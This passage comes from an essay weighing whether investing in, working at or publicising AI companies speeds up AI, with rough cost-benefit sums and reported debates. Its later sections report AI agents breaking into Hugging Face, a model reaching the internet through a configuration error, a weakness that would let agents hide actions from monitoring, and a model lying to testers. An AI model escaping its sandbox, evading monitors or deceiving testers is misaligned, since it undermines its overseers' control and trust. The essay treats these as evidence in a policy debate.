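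In 2026 another investor argued that the exception was out of date, since even the richest technology companies now had to raise money to build data centres. The figures support this. CNA's *Analysts revise AI hyperscaler debt forecasts after Amazon bond sale* (2026) reports that the five biggest builders (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) sold an average of $28 billion of American corporate bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, and $121 billion in 2025. CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026) reports that the same companies, excluding Microsoft, sold about $194 billion between January and early July 2026. Goldman Sachs expected all five to sell $250 billion in 2026 and $400 billion in 2027.

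The debt and cash figures below are from Zawya's *Tech companies tap debt markets to fund AI and cloud expansion* (March 2026). The cash column excludes investments the companies could sell quickly. Alphabet's bond total is from Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo*, which reports that the total was four times what the company had sold in its first 26 years.

| Company | Debt | Cash | Money raised or sought in 2026 |
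|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $105 billion | $87 billion | About $54 billion of bonds in March and $25 billion in July |
| Alphabet | $80 billion | $31 billion | Nearly $60 billion of bonds in four months, then $85 billion of shares |
| Oracle | $131 billion | $38 billion | $45 billion to $50 billion of debt and shares over the year |

But a company can borrow heavily without being short of money. Goldman expected the five to spend about $750 billion on capital projects in 2026 and to take in about $778 billion from their operations, which would cover the projects but leave almost nothing for dividends or acquisitions. Alphabet planned to spend $180 billion to $190 billion, and its operations had brought in $174 billion over the previous year. It raised much more than the difference because it had other uses for the money, including an investment of up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Anyone who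 helps Alphabet raise cash may therefore be helping to fund Anthropic too.

Four of these companies kept borrowing when it became more expensive. The typical extra interest on their two- to four-year bonds, compared with safe debt, rose from 30 basis points in 2025 to 40 in 2026. On $250 billion of bonds, another 10 basis points costs $250 million a year, about a three-thousandth of their planned spending. If a whole market of increasingly wary lenders had so little effect, the saver's $1,000 of shares, which affects lenders only indirectly, can hardly matter.

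This could change if lenders reach their limit, because the companies would then have to rely more on selling shares, and the pass-through would rise. Investors offered nearly five dollars for each dollar of these bonds in February but less than two in July, and Goldman thought market saturation was likely to become a more serious constraint. Oracle is the most exposed of the three companies in the table, with more than three times as much debt as cash. Anthropic, which has promised to spend far more than it raised from its listing, also fails Mowshowitz's test.

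A saver worried about AI who moves from a share fund to a corporate bond fund may make things worse, because bond funds often buy new bonds, and that money goes directly to the companies issuing them. The saver's purchase adds little to a company's funding while other buyers are waiting to buy the same bonds, but it would add considerably more if there were no such buyers.

### Investing in order to donate

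An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, gave a different answer to the 2026 challenge. The employee argued that even if buying the shares speeds up AI, a person can more than make up for it by donating some of the profit.

1. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will probably spend $2 trillion on the AI build-out over the next couple of years if there is no pause, and perhaps $1 trillion if there is one. A pause therefore prevents $1 trillion of spending.
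2. If AI looks unacceptably dangerous, there is at least a 2.5% chance that METR contributes substantially to a pause, and METR's part would be worth 10% of it. The expected reduction is 2.5% × 10% × $1 trillion = $2.5 billion.
3. Another $50 million would double METR's effect, so each dollar donated prevents $50 of AI spending.
4. Someone who buys $5 billion of Nvidia shares, half of which reaches the build-out, adds $2.5 billion. A return one percentage point higher on $5 billion is $50 million. Donating that cancels the harm.

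Nvidia had beaten the main American share index by about 500% over five years, so the employee thought investing and donating was more than a hundred times better.

The $2 trillion makes more sense as the whole industry's spending, since Nvidia mostly sells the chips that others buy. More seriously, the 2.5% applies only if AI looks unacceptably dangerous. If the chance of that is 40%, each dollar donated prevents $20 of spending instead of $50. The third step is the weakest because it assumes that METR's next $50 million would achieve as much as everything it already does, although the employee put its whole budget at a few million dollars. An organisation that suddenly gets ten times as much money will struggle to spend it equally well. If the new money does a tenth as much good, each dollar prevents $2 of spending, and the investor has to donate 25% of the $5 billion, or $1.25 billion,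 to break even.

On the other hand, the employee's assumption that half the money reaches the build-out is far too high, which favors the opposing side. If only 1% gets through, the $5 billion adds $50 million to AI spending. Even if each donated dollar prevents just $2 of spending, donating $25 million, or 0.5% of the investment, would cancel that. The calculation also treats a dollar of spending prevented by a pause as equal to a dollar added by an investor, but a pause would probably do more good per dollar because it would come when AI looked dangerous and would hold back many companies at once.

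Nvidia's past returns don't help much in predicting its future returns, because its share price already reflects the growth investors expect. AI shares may still do better than others on average, but part of the extra return would be compensation for the risk of a crash. In a bad decade, the investor would have no extra profit to donate.

The investor who had raised the challenge replied that companies can spend money on politics too. Perhaps each dollar of lobbying against a pause adds $20 to expected AI spending. If companies put 1% of the extra $2.5 billion into lobbying, that $25 million adds $500 million to AI spending, and the return needed to make up for everything rises only from 1% to about 1.2%. If they put in 10%, it rises to 2.9%. They probably wouldn't put in that much, since lobbying is cheap compared with data centres and they can already afford as much of it as they want.

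The reply is stronger as an objection to the donation. If a charity spends $50 million campaigning for a pause, companies may respond by spending $50 million of their own, whoever owns their shares. The charity's money then achieves much less than $50 per dollar. This applies less to METR, because its main product is evidence about what models can do, and a company can't cancel that out simply by spending the same amount.

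### Mission hedging

Mission hedging, which is part of Tallinn's defence, is a reason to hold AI shares even if they earn no more than other shares on average, because the donor has more money in scenarios where the problem is worse.

Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. An ordinary fund turns $1,000 into $1,200 in both cases, while AI shares turn it into $1,800 if progress is fast and $600 if it's slow, so the average return is the same. If a donated dollar does three times as much good when progress is fast, donating the proceeds of the ordinary fund does as much good on average as donating $2,400 when progress is slow. The equivalent figure for the AI shares is $3,000, so holding them as a hedge does 25% more good.

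But if progress is too fast for the money to be used in time, a dollar might do half as much good as in the slow world. The ordinary fund is then worth $900 and the AI shares $750, so the hedge does 17% less good. A donor could end up with twice the money but only a year or two to spend it on safety research that takes five, in which case giving now is better.

AI shares may also fail to rise when AI becomes dangerous. The company that gets ahead could be privately owned or Chinese, or competition could push the price of AI services so low that nobody makes much profit. A serious accident might lead governments to shut down data centres, and the shares would collapse just when the public was most willing to listen to safety researchers.

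A donor's choice also depends on what other donors own. Much of the money for AI safety comes, or will soon come, from people who got rich from AI companies, such as Tallinn and Anthropic's founders. If AI shares soar, the field will have plenty of money whatever a small donor does. If they crash, many of its funders will be poorer, and a donor who kept bonds or non-AI shares could keep a good research group going. A small donor may therefore hedge better by owning fewer AI shares than average.

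### A $100,000 index fund

Suppose the saver has $100,000 in an index fund, of which 30% is in AI-related companies, and this $30,000 earns two percentage points a year more than its replacement would. That gives him an extra $600 a year to donate. The table compares a pass-through of 50%, as if he had bought new shares, with one of 1% for each year that he holds them. Both cases use the earlier assumption that a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and both subtract the lives that earlier AI would save.

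| | Pass-through of 50% | Pass-through of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI spending | $15,000, once | $300 a year |
| Acceleration | A third of a second | Under a hundredth of a second a year |
| Expected lives lost | 0.5 | 0.01 a year |
| AI spending each donated dollar must prevent | $25 over one year, or $2.50 over ten | 50 cents |

At the METR employee's rate of $50 of AI spending prevented per dollar donated, one year's donation prevents $30,000, which is enough in both columns. At the more cautious rate of $2, it prevents $1,200. That is four times what he needs with the lower pass-through, but with the higher one he would have to donate for more than twelve years.

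He doesn't need to believe either figure. If a good malaria charity saves a life for about $5,000, his $600 saves 0.12 lives a year, about twelve times the yearly loss at a pass-through of 1%. At 50%, making up for one year's loss would take a little over four years. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would still want to reduce the risk itself.

All of these sums are weak because he could donate $600 without owning any AI shares. The donation helps justify the shares only if he gives it because of their extra return. If he'd give the same amount anyway, he should compare the shares' harm only with what he gains from them. He could set up a yearly payment of $600 now and keep it going in years when AI shares do badly.

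Leaving the fund would achieve very little. Moving his $30,000 into other shares would cut AI spending by $300 a year at the 1% pass-through, and he would no longer own a large part of the market that his pension is meant to follow. His original decision to put $100,000 into shares instead of bonds had a larger effect by Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier of five, which implies that it added $500,000 to the value of the market, including $150,000 in AI companies. If those companies sell 2% of their shares each year and spend half of the proceeds on AI, his decision adds $1,500 a year to AI spending. That is five times the effect of leaving the fund, but it brings AI forward by only about a thirtieth of a second.

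These figures are averages, since one saver's purchase will usually change nothing. But a university endowment that publicly sells its AI shares may influence students and politicians even if it doesn't affect the price. A policy researcher with $300,000 in a single AI company also has a good reason to sell, even if selling doesn't slow AI at all, because she would lose money if her advice led to strict regulation.

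## Deciding what to say in public about AI's capabilities

The university researcher with early access to a new model has nothing to sell and takes no money from a developer. If her demonstration of the model speeds up AI, it does so by influencing other people. Investors may learn that something works and expect larger profits from it. Rival developers may decide to copy the approach, and a student who was going to study physics may choose AI instead.

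OpenAI's founders thought about their own results in much the same way. OpenAI (2024) published some of their early emails after one of them, Elon Musk, sued the company. In February 2016 Musk warned that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year. He wanted a significant result within six to nine months, good enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice". In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, argued for a bigger budget to expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000. Part of his evidence came from a competitor, Facebook, which had published a paper showing how to train a large image model on 256 chips with little loss of efficiency.

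A month later, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk told his co-founders that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". They spent the next six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company, which could raise far more money than a charity. The episode is only weak evidence that demonstrations attract capital, because Musk and two of the other co-founders had already agreed in July that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. The talks also failed, and OpenAI didn't announce a for-profit arm until March 2019. Musk was also an insider, who would have heard about the win even if OpenAI had kept it private.

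Publicity can also mislead investors. When DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Langford complained in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* of "giddy overstatement", including a claim that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. He pointed out that researchers had known for a decade that one search method was unusually effective at Go, so AlphaGo's success might not carry over to games where that method works badly. An expert who explains such limits in public is also discussing AI's capabilities, but is more likely to discourage investors.

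### New demonstrations and old news

Suppose the researcher speaks to 300 people about a model that is already on sale, and the talk leads 30 of them to subscribe for a year at $20 a month. If half of the $7,200 they pay goes into AI development, it brings AI forward by less than a tenth of a second. Recruitment matters more. If one such talk in a hundred leads a student to spend ten years on capabilities work at $500,000 a year, and half of that work would have been done without the student, the average talk brings AI forward by about another half a second.

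These figures support Mowshowitz's doubt that anyone without a broadcast audience can do much harm by spreading hype. If its viewers responded as the 300 people at the lecture did, a video with three million viewers would have ten thousand times the effect, which is more than an hour and a half. They'd probably respond less, because people who attend a lecture are already interested.

If the model isn't out yet, the researcher may be the first to show investors what it can do, but the developer will presumably do so within weeks anyway. Suppose she persuades them to invest $10 million two weeks early, and they invest $10 million less later as a result. With total spending growing by 50% a year, the net effect is only about 1.5% of the usual effect, or three seconds. Explaining a new technique that developers hadn't thought of would be different, because that is capabilities work even if she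 does it in a public talk.

Audience size can be a poor guide to influence when the listeners are unusual. In 2009, Yudkowsky spoke for four hours with one person, Tallinn, who went on to fund both DeepMind and Anthropic.

### DeepMind's quieter years

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group Yudkowsky co-founded that is concerned with the dangers of AI. In *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* (2023), he praised DeepMind for drawing less attention to its results. He thought it had been at the forefront of AGI hype from about 2013 to 2016 and had held back since. For example, he said it could have promoted AlphaStar, its program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, much harder. He guessed that DeepMind was deliberately avoiding making AGI look "sexy", probably weakening its position in the race somewhat.

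He wasn't endorsing the company. He was sad that it had published Chinchilla, a study of how to get more out of a given amount of computing power, and wanted it to stop capabilities research until people understood alignment far better.

The replies to his post cast doubt on the example. AlphaStar never played an official series against the world's best player, and one commenter said strong players could beat it once they got used to it, so DeepMind may have kept quiet because the program fell short. Others thought DeepMind had promoted later systems, such as its general-purpose agent Gato, quite enthusiastically. But one reader pointed out that DeepMind had stopped doing things like the AlphaGo documentary and the heavily publicised match against the top Go player. Another said DeepMind had surpassed OpenAI's language model GPT-3 within a year of its release and then told nobody for another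 year. If that's right, it is a much better example than AlphaStar, because DeepMind had an impressive result and chose not to show it.

It's less clear how much the silence achieved, because OpenAI soon released ChatGPT with little more than a blog post and a simple website. People were excited because they could try it for themselves.

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching it would affect the AI race. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicising it less than GPT-3. But OpenAI added that, judging by its recent launches, reducing publicity has limited effect when a new capability is easy to use. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this conclusion, though ChatGPT does support it. The decision to release a model probably matters much more than anything people say about it afterwards.

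Silence also has a downside. One reader said DeepMind's approach made him nervous because he didn't want to be "blindsided by something extremely capable" whose properties a company had decided in private.

### Have warnings advertised AI?

On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman was right, Yudkowsky's warnings about AGI helped attract people and funding to its development.

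Altman may not have been serious. He also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a Bloomberg newsletter reposted on a blog, treats the tweet as possible trolling. Yudkowsky said he couldn't know, and Altman declined to comment. As head of OpenAI, Altman also benefits from sharing responsibility for the race with his best-known critic. Still, other evidence supports parts of what Altman said.

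The evidence for DeepMind is that Tallinn became an early backer after Yudkowsky convinced him of the danger, so a warning did lead to an investment. It is less clear whether DeepMind would have struggled without his money. If hardly anyone took AGI seriously at the time, other investors must have been harder to find than they were for Anthropic a decade later, which makes it more likely that the money mattered. Altman wasn't at DeepMind, though, and was presumably repeating what he'd heard.

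Altman is a much better witness on OpenAI. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces his message to Musk of 25 May 2015. Altman had concluded that "almost definitely not" was the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit, and thought he could recruit many of the top 50 people in the field. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* notes that both men had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and that both met Bostrom in 2015. According to the Bloomberg newsletter, Yudkowsky had also helped convince Musk that the risk was serious.

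All this makes it very likely that worry about AI influenced OpenAI's founding, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wouldn't have been founded without that worry. Altman was asking a worried billionaire for help, so he had a reason to stress the danger whatever his own motives were. He also wanted to beat Google, and many people want that without being worried about AI.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that OpenAI made the whole field 5% faster for ten years, which would bring AI forward by six months. If the warnings raised the chance of its founding by 20 percentage points, they brought AI forward by about five weeks in expectation. That is far more than the effect of any job or investment discussed so far, except on the highest estimates. If a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the warnings added about 0.1 points of risk through OpenAI. They also persuaded many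 people to study the problem and others, like Tallinn, to pay for the work. I think it's quite plausible that this reduced the risk by more than 0.1 points, but nobody has measured it.

Tallinn and Musk believed the warning about AI, not just the claim that it would be powerful, and decided that careful people should build or fund it before careless ones did. So "advertising" isn't quite the right word for what happened, either. Yudkowsky was appalled, and later said he had cried by himself at night after OpenAI's creation. Someone who tells powerful people that a technology is dangerous should also tell them what not to do about it.

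A general warning can't do much of this damage in 2026. Learning that AGI might be possible was valuable to an investor in 2010, but companies spending $730 billion in a year already know it. But a warning about a particular model can still help sell it. When a developer says its model is too good at finding security flaws to release, it also tells future customers what the model can do.

### Measurements that investors can use

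METR publishes estimates of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in about half of its attempts. Safety researchers use it to judge how soon dangerous systems might arrive, and investors use it too.

Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay for start-up founders, called the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". It extrapolated from METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months, and projected that agents would reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037. The essay told founders that the ambitious version of their plans had just become realistic.

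METR (2026) is much more careful. It notes that the tasks in one of its main sets are entirely self-contained, while most work that takes a person months requires collaboration, and that none of its tasks involve back-and-forth between a model and a person. METR therefore sees no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the usual feedback from a manager. METR has not tested anything close to a century of work.

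Developers have used outside measurements too. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and in December 2024 it promoted its o3 model with the model's score on them. A score on problems written by a respected outside group is more persuasive than a score on problems OpenAI wrote itself.

None of this shows how much money the measurements brought in. Sequoia had other ways of learning that agents were improving. Its essay relies heavily on products that founders could try, and it thanks Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Noam Brown of OpenAI, among others, for reading drafts. Without METR, Sequoia would probably have given the same advice with a less impressive graph. But suppose the graph did attract an extra $1 billion of AI spending, which would bring AI forward by six hours. METR's work would make up for that if it cut the risk of extinction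 by about one in 150,000.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argues that publishing what models and agents can and can't do significantly reduces the risk from AI, even though it may increase investment. He would share the tests, the results, and even small improvements in how to build an agent when these are hard to separate from the results.

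His second argument was that better agents might be neutral or even good for safety. One reader doubted this because it seemed to depend on agents working in steps that people could follow. The reader expected developers to rely more on trial-and-error training in complicated environments, which is roughly what Mechanize now sells them. The reader seems right about that, but still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and the first argument doesn't depend on the second.

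Governments and companies have also made plans that depend on measuring AI capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. In many such commitments, a company agrees to add protections or stop if its model reaches a certain level of capability. Open Philanthropy has pointed out that these commitments work only if somebody can measure capabilities accurately, and in its call for research it thought the tests weren't on track to do that.

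Good measurements change specialists' minds too. In early 2026 a forecaster predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours. A month later, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, compared with five for a model released two and a half months earlier. She didn't take the exact number literally, but she concluded that her forecast was too low. Anyone planning a two-year safety project needs to know early if capabilities are advancing faster than expected. Investors would find the same estimate useful, and METR can't publish it for safety researchers alone.

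### What publicity has done for regulation

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told *Time* in 2023 that he was more optimistic than he had been a decade earlier. He said recent advances and warnings from leading scientists, such as that year's pause letter, had "made governments receptive" to the message that they needed to act on safety (CHAI, *100 Most Influential People in AI*, 2023). Russell had signed the letter, so he isn't a neutral judge of its influence. He also credits the advances as well as the warnings, and the letter might have had a much smaller audience a year earlier, before ChatGPT gave millions of people their first direct experience of a capable model.

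The same is true of 2026. Members of Congress proposed their bills after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the attack from that of years of warnings about such attacks. The warnings probably helped politicians understand what had happened. Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, but a poll can't show whether they got that impression from safety campaigners, from the developers' own announcements or from using the products.

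A talk about AI's capabilities can be worth giving even if it makes regulation only slightly more likely. A law that delayed dangerous AI by one month would gain about 2.6 million seconds, while the researcher's talk to 300 people brings dangerous AI closer by a little over half a second. The talk breaks even if it raises the chance of such a law by one in four million. This isn't an absurd hope, since her audience is nearly a millionth of the American population. But a talk that leaves people impressed and unworried could lower the chance of the law by just as much, which would add to the time lost instead of offsetting it.

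### Four questions before publishing

1. Is it already known? Repeating what anyone can see by trying a product does very little. It also matters who knows. If developers already understand a capability and the public doesn't, publishing it informs voters without teaching developers anything. For new research ideas, a commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* recommends keeping quiet about anything that developers are bound to discover on the way to AGI, and discussing it freely once somebody else has published it. This can go too far. In 2018 MIRI began keeping most of its new research private by default. Someone involved later said that they had been overly cautious, had too little evidence that sharing would speed up AI, and should have told other safety researchers more.

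2. Who will act on it? A few hundred ordinary listeners will do little. One rich listener or one gifted student may do a lot, and the speaker should think about what that person is likely to do next.

3. Does the risk come across? Mowshowitz assumed that a worried person would mention the risks, but a minute of caution after half an hour of astonishing results probably won't stay in anyone's mind. The researcher could try the talk on a few people and ask them afterwards what they remember and what they'd like to do. If they want to buy the product, she should change the talk.

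4. Could a smaller audience serve? A regulator or the developer's safety team can often act on a finding without anyone else hearing about it. If they ignore it, or if the point is to change a law, the public needs to know.

If the researcher only wants to show that the new model writes better software, she can leave that to the developer's marketing department. If she has found that the model lies to the people testing it, she should tell the developer and a regulator immediately. After the model is released, she can demonstrate the lying in public, leaving out any detail that would mainly help someone build a better model.

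## What taking part can achieve, and how it can go wrong

A safety researcher can catch a new model lying before its release only if the developer gives her early access. People who oppose withdrawal make a similar argument about jobs and investments. They say that someone who stays out may avoid speeding AI up by a few seconds, but gives up whatever they could have learned or changed as an employee or investor.

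### If the worried people leave

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* (2023) argues that nearly all withdrawal does more harm than good. It accepts that slowing AI by law, or by agreement among developers, might be worthwhile, but objects to people staying out one at a time. Most AI researchers carry on regardless, it argues, so each refusal leaves the field with a smaller share of people who take the danger seriously.

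The critic expected this to damage safety research first. There were already more qualified people than safety jobs, and many of those jobs are at developers that worry about AI risk. Researchers who work elsewhere have less computing power and no access to the newest models, and the engineers who build those models are less likely to read their work. The critic also thought that start-ups, investment firms and online communities would have fewer people willing to argue that AI is dangerous.

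That last drawback is probably small. The legal software engineer's firm doesn't decide when anyone trains a new model, so she could persuade all her colleagues and still change very little. Her work there also speeds up AI by only about a second a year, so the dispute matters little in her case. It matters far more at frontier developers, where a worried employee could do more harm and might also have more influence.

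The critic's best example was a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the leaders of all the major AI companies signed it, as did the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The critic asked why the organisers had put names like these at the top instead of Yudkowsky's. Presumably they expected the public to trust people who had built AI. The critic argued that if everyone who worried about AI had refused to work on it, the experts would have told governments there was nothing to fear.

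One commenter thought this was backwards, because Russell and Bengio gain much of their credibility from not working at a leading developer. A warning is less convincing if the speaker's salary depends on building the technology. The critic answered that both men had made their names by publishing ordinary AI research, which people worried about AI now discourage. The commenter replied that it would take decades to run out of such professors, which was longer than he expected to have. Hinton's case supports both sides. He became famous for his work on neural networks, and he left Google in the same month as the statement so he could talk freely about the dangers.

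The company leaders' support also had limits. The 2023 statement didn't call for any restrictions. The pause letter two months earlier did, but Musk was the only company leader to sign it. In 2025 more than 50,000 people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The prominent signatories named in the AI Safety Newsletter are Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, and religious and political figures. Insiders give a warning more authority, but they seem much more willing to describe a risk than to ask for limits on their employers.

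The critic suspected that fear makes people judge the evidence unevenly, so that they readily believe a published paper will bring dangerous AI sooner through a long chain of causes, but doubt that a worried engineer can make AI safer through an equally long one. The complaint is fair, because nobody has measured either chain very well. But the critic's further claim, that most people would do better to stop thinking about timelines altogether, doesn't follow from it.

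Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, wrote the main reply. He agreed that most of the harms were real but thought the critic had replaced one blanket rule with another. He argued that some actions achieve a lot while barely speeding up AI, that others speed it up a lot and achieve little, and that people can't tell which kind they are considering if they decide in advance not to check. He also wanted people to reassess their choices later. Someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety should ask after a while what she is working on, whether she is making the arguments she meant to make, and whether her colleagues are changing her mind in ways she wouldn't have approved of. An investor should ask what influence he has over the companies he funds and how he is using it. Tallinn's account of his investments is discouraging by that standard.

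### What eleven experts advised

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities. These were the people it thought best informed, and eleven of them answered. It published their replies in *Anonymous advice* and said that the question is hard and that reasonable people disagree about it.

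Four of the eleven were against such jobs by default. One of them imagined that humanity would survive only five years after inventing AGI, and that a safety problem would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study or ten years with one. Researchers could do half the work in the five years after AGI, but they would need ten years beforehand for the other half, and faster AI progress would shorten that time. Another called it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up AI so that friendlier or more careful developers get there first. A third thought there was no plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world, and advised people to work only for companies that don't push the frontier, don't publish their advances and don't draw newcomers into the field. The legal software firm might narrowly pass that test, unless it makes AI look so profitable that others enter the field.

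Most of the others thought that the harm one person does is small and that the benefits can outweigh it. One pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds a six-thousandth to the field. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, that person would speed it up by nearly an hour and a half each year. On the earlier assumption that a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the researcher would have to reduce the risk by one in 600,000 each year to make up for this. The field has grown so much since 2021 that the required reduction would now be far smaller.

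The experts who were open to such jobs attached different conditions:

- One favoured junior jobs at developers because a beginner learns more than she contributes, but warned against raising money for a developer or promoting its results, which speeds AI up without teaching much that is useful for safety.
- Another would accept a junior job for the sake of the skills, but a job taken in order to argue for safety only if it was very senior.
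- A third was most worried about published work on whatever is holding AGI back, such as more efficient training of large models, and told students not to worry about their projects.
- A fourth thought the main thing was trust between the leading developers. Lowering one developer's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it by one percentage point would justify a capabilities job, but a tenth of a point might not.

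That last condition is precise but almost impossible to check, and the expert advised people who can't judge their effect on such relationships to avoid capabilities research entirely. The survey can't show which view is most common, because 80,000 Hours chose people it knew would disagree and half of them didn't reply.

### Safety research inside the developers

Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues against working on a developer's safety team, which even people who refuse capabilities work often consider acceptable. He thinks engineers make models more complicated, and connect them to more of the world, faster than anyone can invent ways to contain them. He also argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products. A safety researcher who describes a dangerous capability may give colleagues the idea of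 building it, and managers can move her to other work when competition gets tougher. Her team also makes the company look responsible to recruits, politicians and customers.

His only evidence for the claim about moving researchers to other work was a third-hand rumour about Google that he couldn't confirm. The claim about recruits is better supported, by Amodei's own account of why people joined Anthropic.

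80,000 Hours disagreed with Ellen, replying that it advertises jobs at frontier developers, even ones unrelated to safety, because they can be the best step for some of its readers. It also guesses that slower progress on capabilities would be better, other things being equal. Ellen objected that readers can click straight through to an advertisement without seeing the warnings in the organization's longer articles.

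Another reader argued that if a worried person turns down a safety job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will still get its good publicity. Ellen answered that this treats each decision as if nobody else were making one. He wanted 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to all stop recommending these jobs at the same time, so that a whole community would notice that something was wrong. As with the proposed boycott of Anthropic, the effect would depend on how many people joined in and how hard they were to replace.

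In September 2026 another critic argued that much safety work changes little because developers adjust their own spending to it. A developer pays for safety because accidents drive away customers and bring lawsuits and regulation. It stops spending more on safety when another dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. If a charity then pays for $10 million of tests that the developer would have run anyway, the developer can spend its own $10 million on something else. If all of that money goes into AI development, the donation speeds up AI progress by nearly four minutes.

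The critic thought public alarm worked in much the same way, like a thermostat. Accidents frighten people, which leads companies and governments to take more care. Accidents then become rarer and the fear fades. Preventing a frightening but survivable accident may therefore also prevent the extra care it would have prompted. The critic still thought some safety work could be useful. Companies have little commercial reason to fund very ambitious research or ways of checking that countries obey a treaty, so extra money for these doesn't just replace money they would have spent. Safety staff who worry about extinction may also refuse to hide a problem in a way that leaves the model deceptive.

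Events after the Hugging Face attack partly fit this account, since OpenAI tightened its security a good deal. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review. One would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI evidently hadn't found every weakness through its own spending, so the outside work helped, at least for a while.

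The thermostat argument also relies on the next accident being small enough to survive and alarming enough to produce a good law, which is a lot to expect. Such accidents already have victims. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### The employees' letter

If worried employees have influence, it should have been visible in 2026. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

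In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz cites a rough count from that evening, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He said the letter noticeably raised his hopes of survival. In 2023 he had called working on capabilities "maximally bad", but only people at the companies that do such work could have produced a letter like this.

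The signatories agreed less than one might assume from their number. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that new government instruments wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, mainly wanted everyone to know that others also saw a possible need to coordinate.

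Schulman's reason is a good one. In Grace's two-player game, each player does better by holding off if the other does too, so it helps to know what the other is thinking. Even a letter from distinguished outsiders couldn't have shown OpenAI what Anthropic's chief science officer would support. So it's fair to credit insiders with the letter's value as evidence, though two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

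It's harder to credit the letter with changing anyone's policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but their leaders were already moving in the same direction. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Altman said in an interview the same day that developers might have to pace AI, and that he linked the question to the incident at his own company. Demis Hassabis had recently called for an international standards body, with support from Altman and Musk. Amodei signed the letter himself, so employees can't claim that it changed his mind. They also appealed to the American government, but its president called the danger a hoax seven weeks later.

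### The pauses in training

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September because one of them had used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, after fixing flaws found by its own AI agents, which it had told to try to break out. Such an incident could have forced a pause even at a company with no employees worried about safety, though a less worried company might have fixed the error and carried on.

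Other delays owed more to the company's own rules. Inc. Russia reports that on 18 November OpenAI acknowledged holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet internal safety standards. People inside the company had to set those standards and insist on them when that meant delaying a release. But a company worried only about lawsuits would have safety standards too, and outsiders can't tell how much stricter OpenAI's were.

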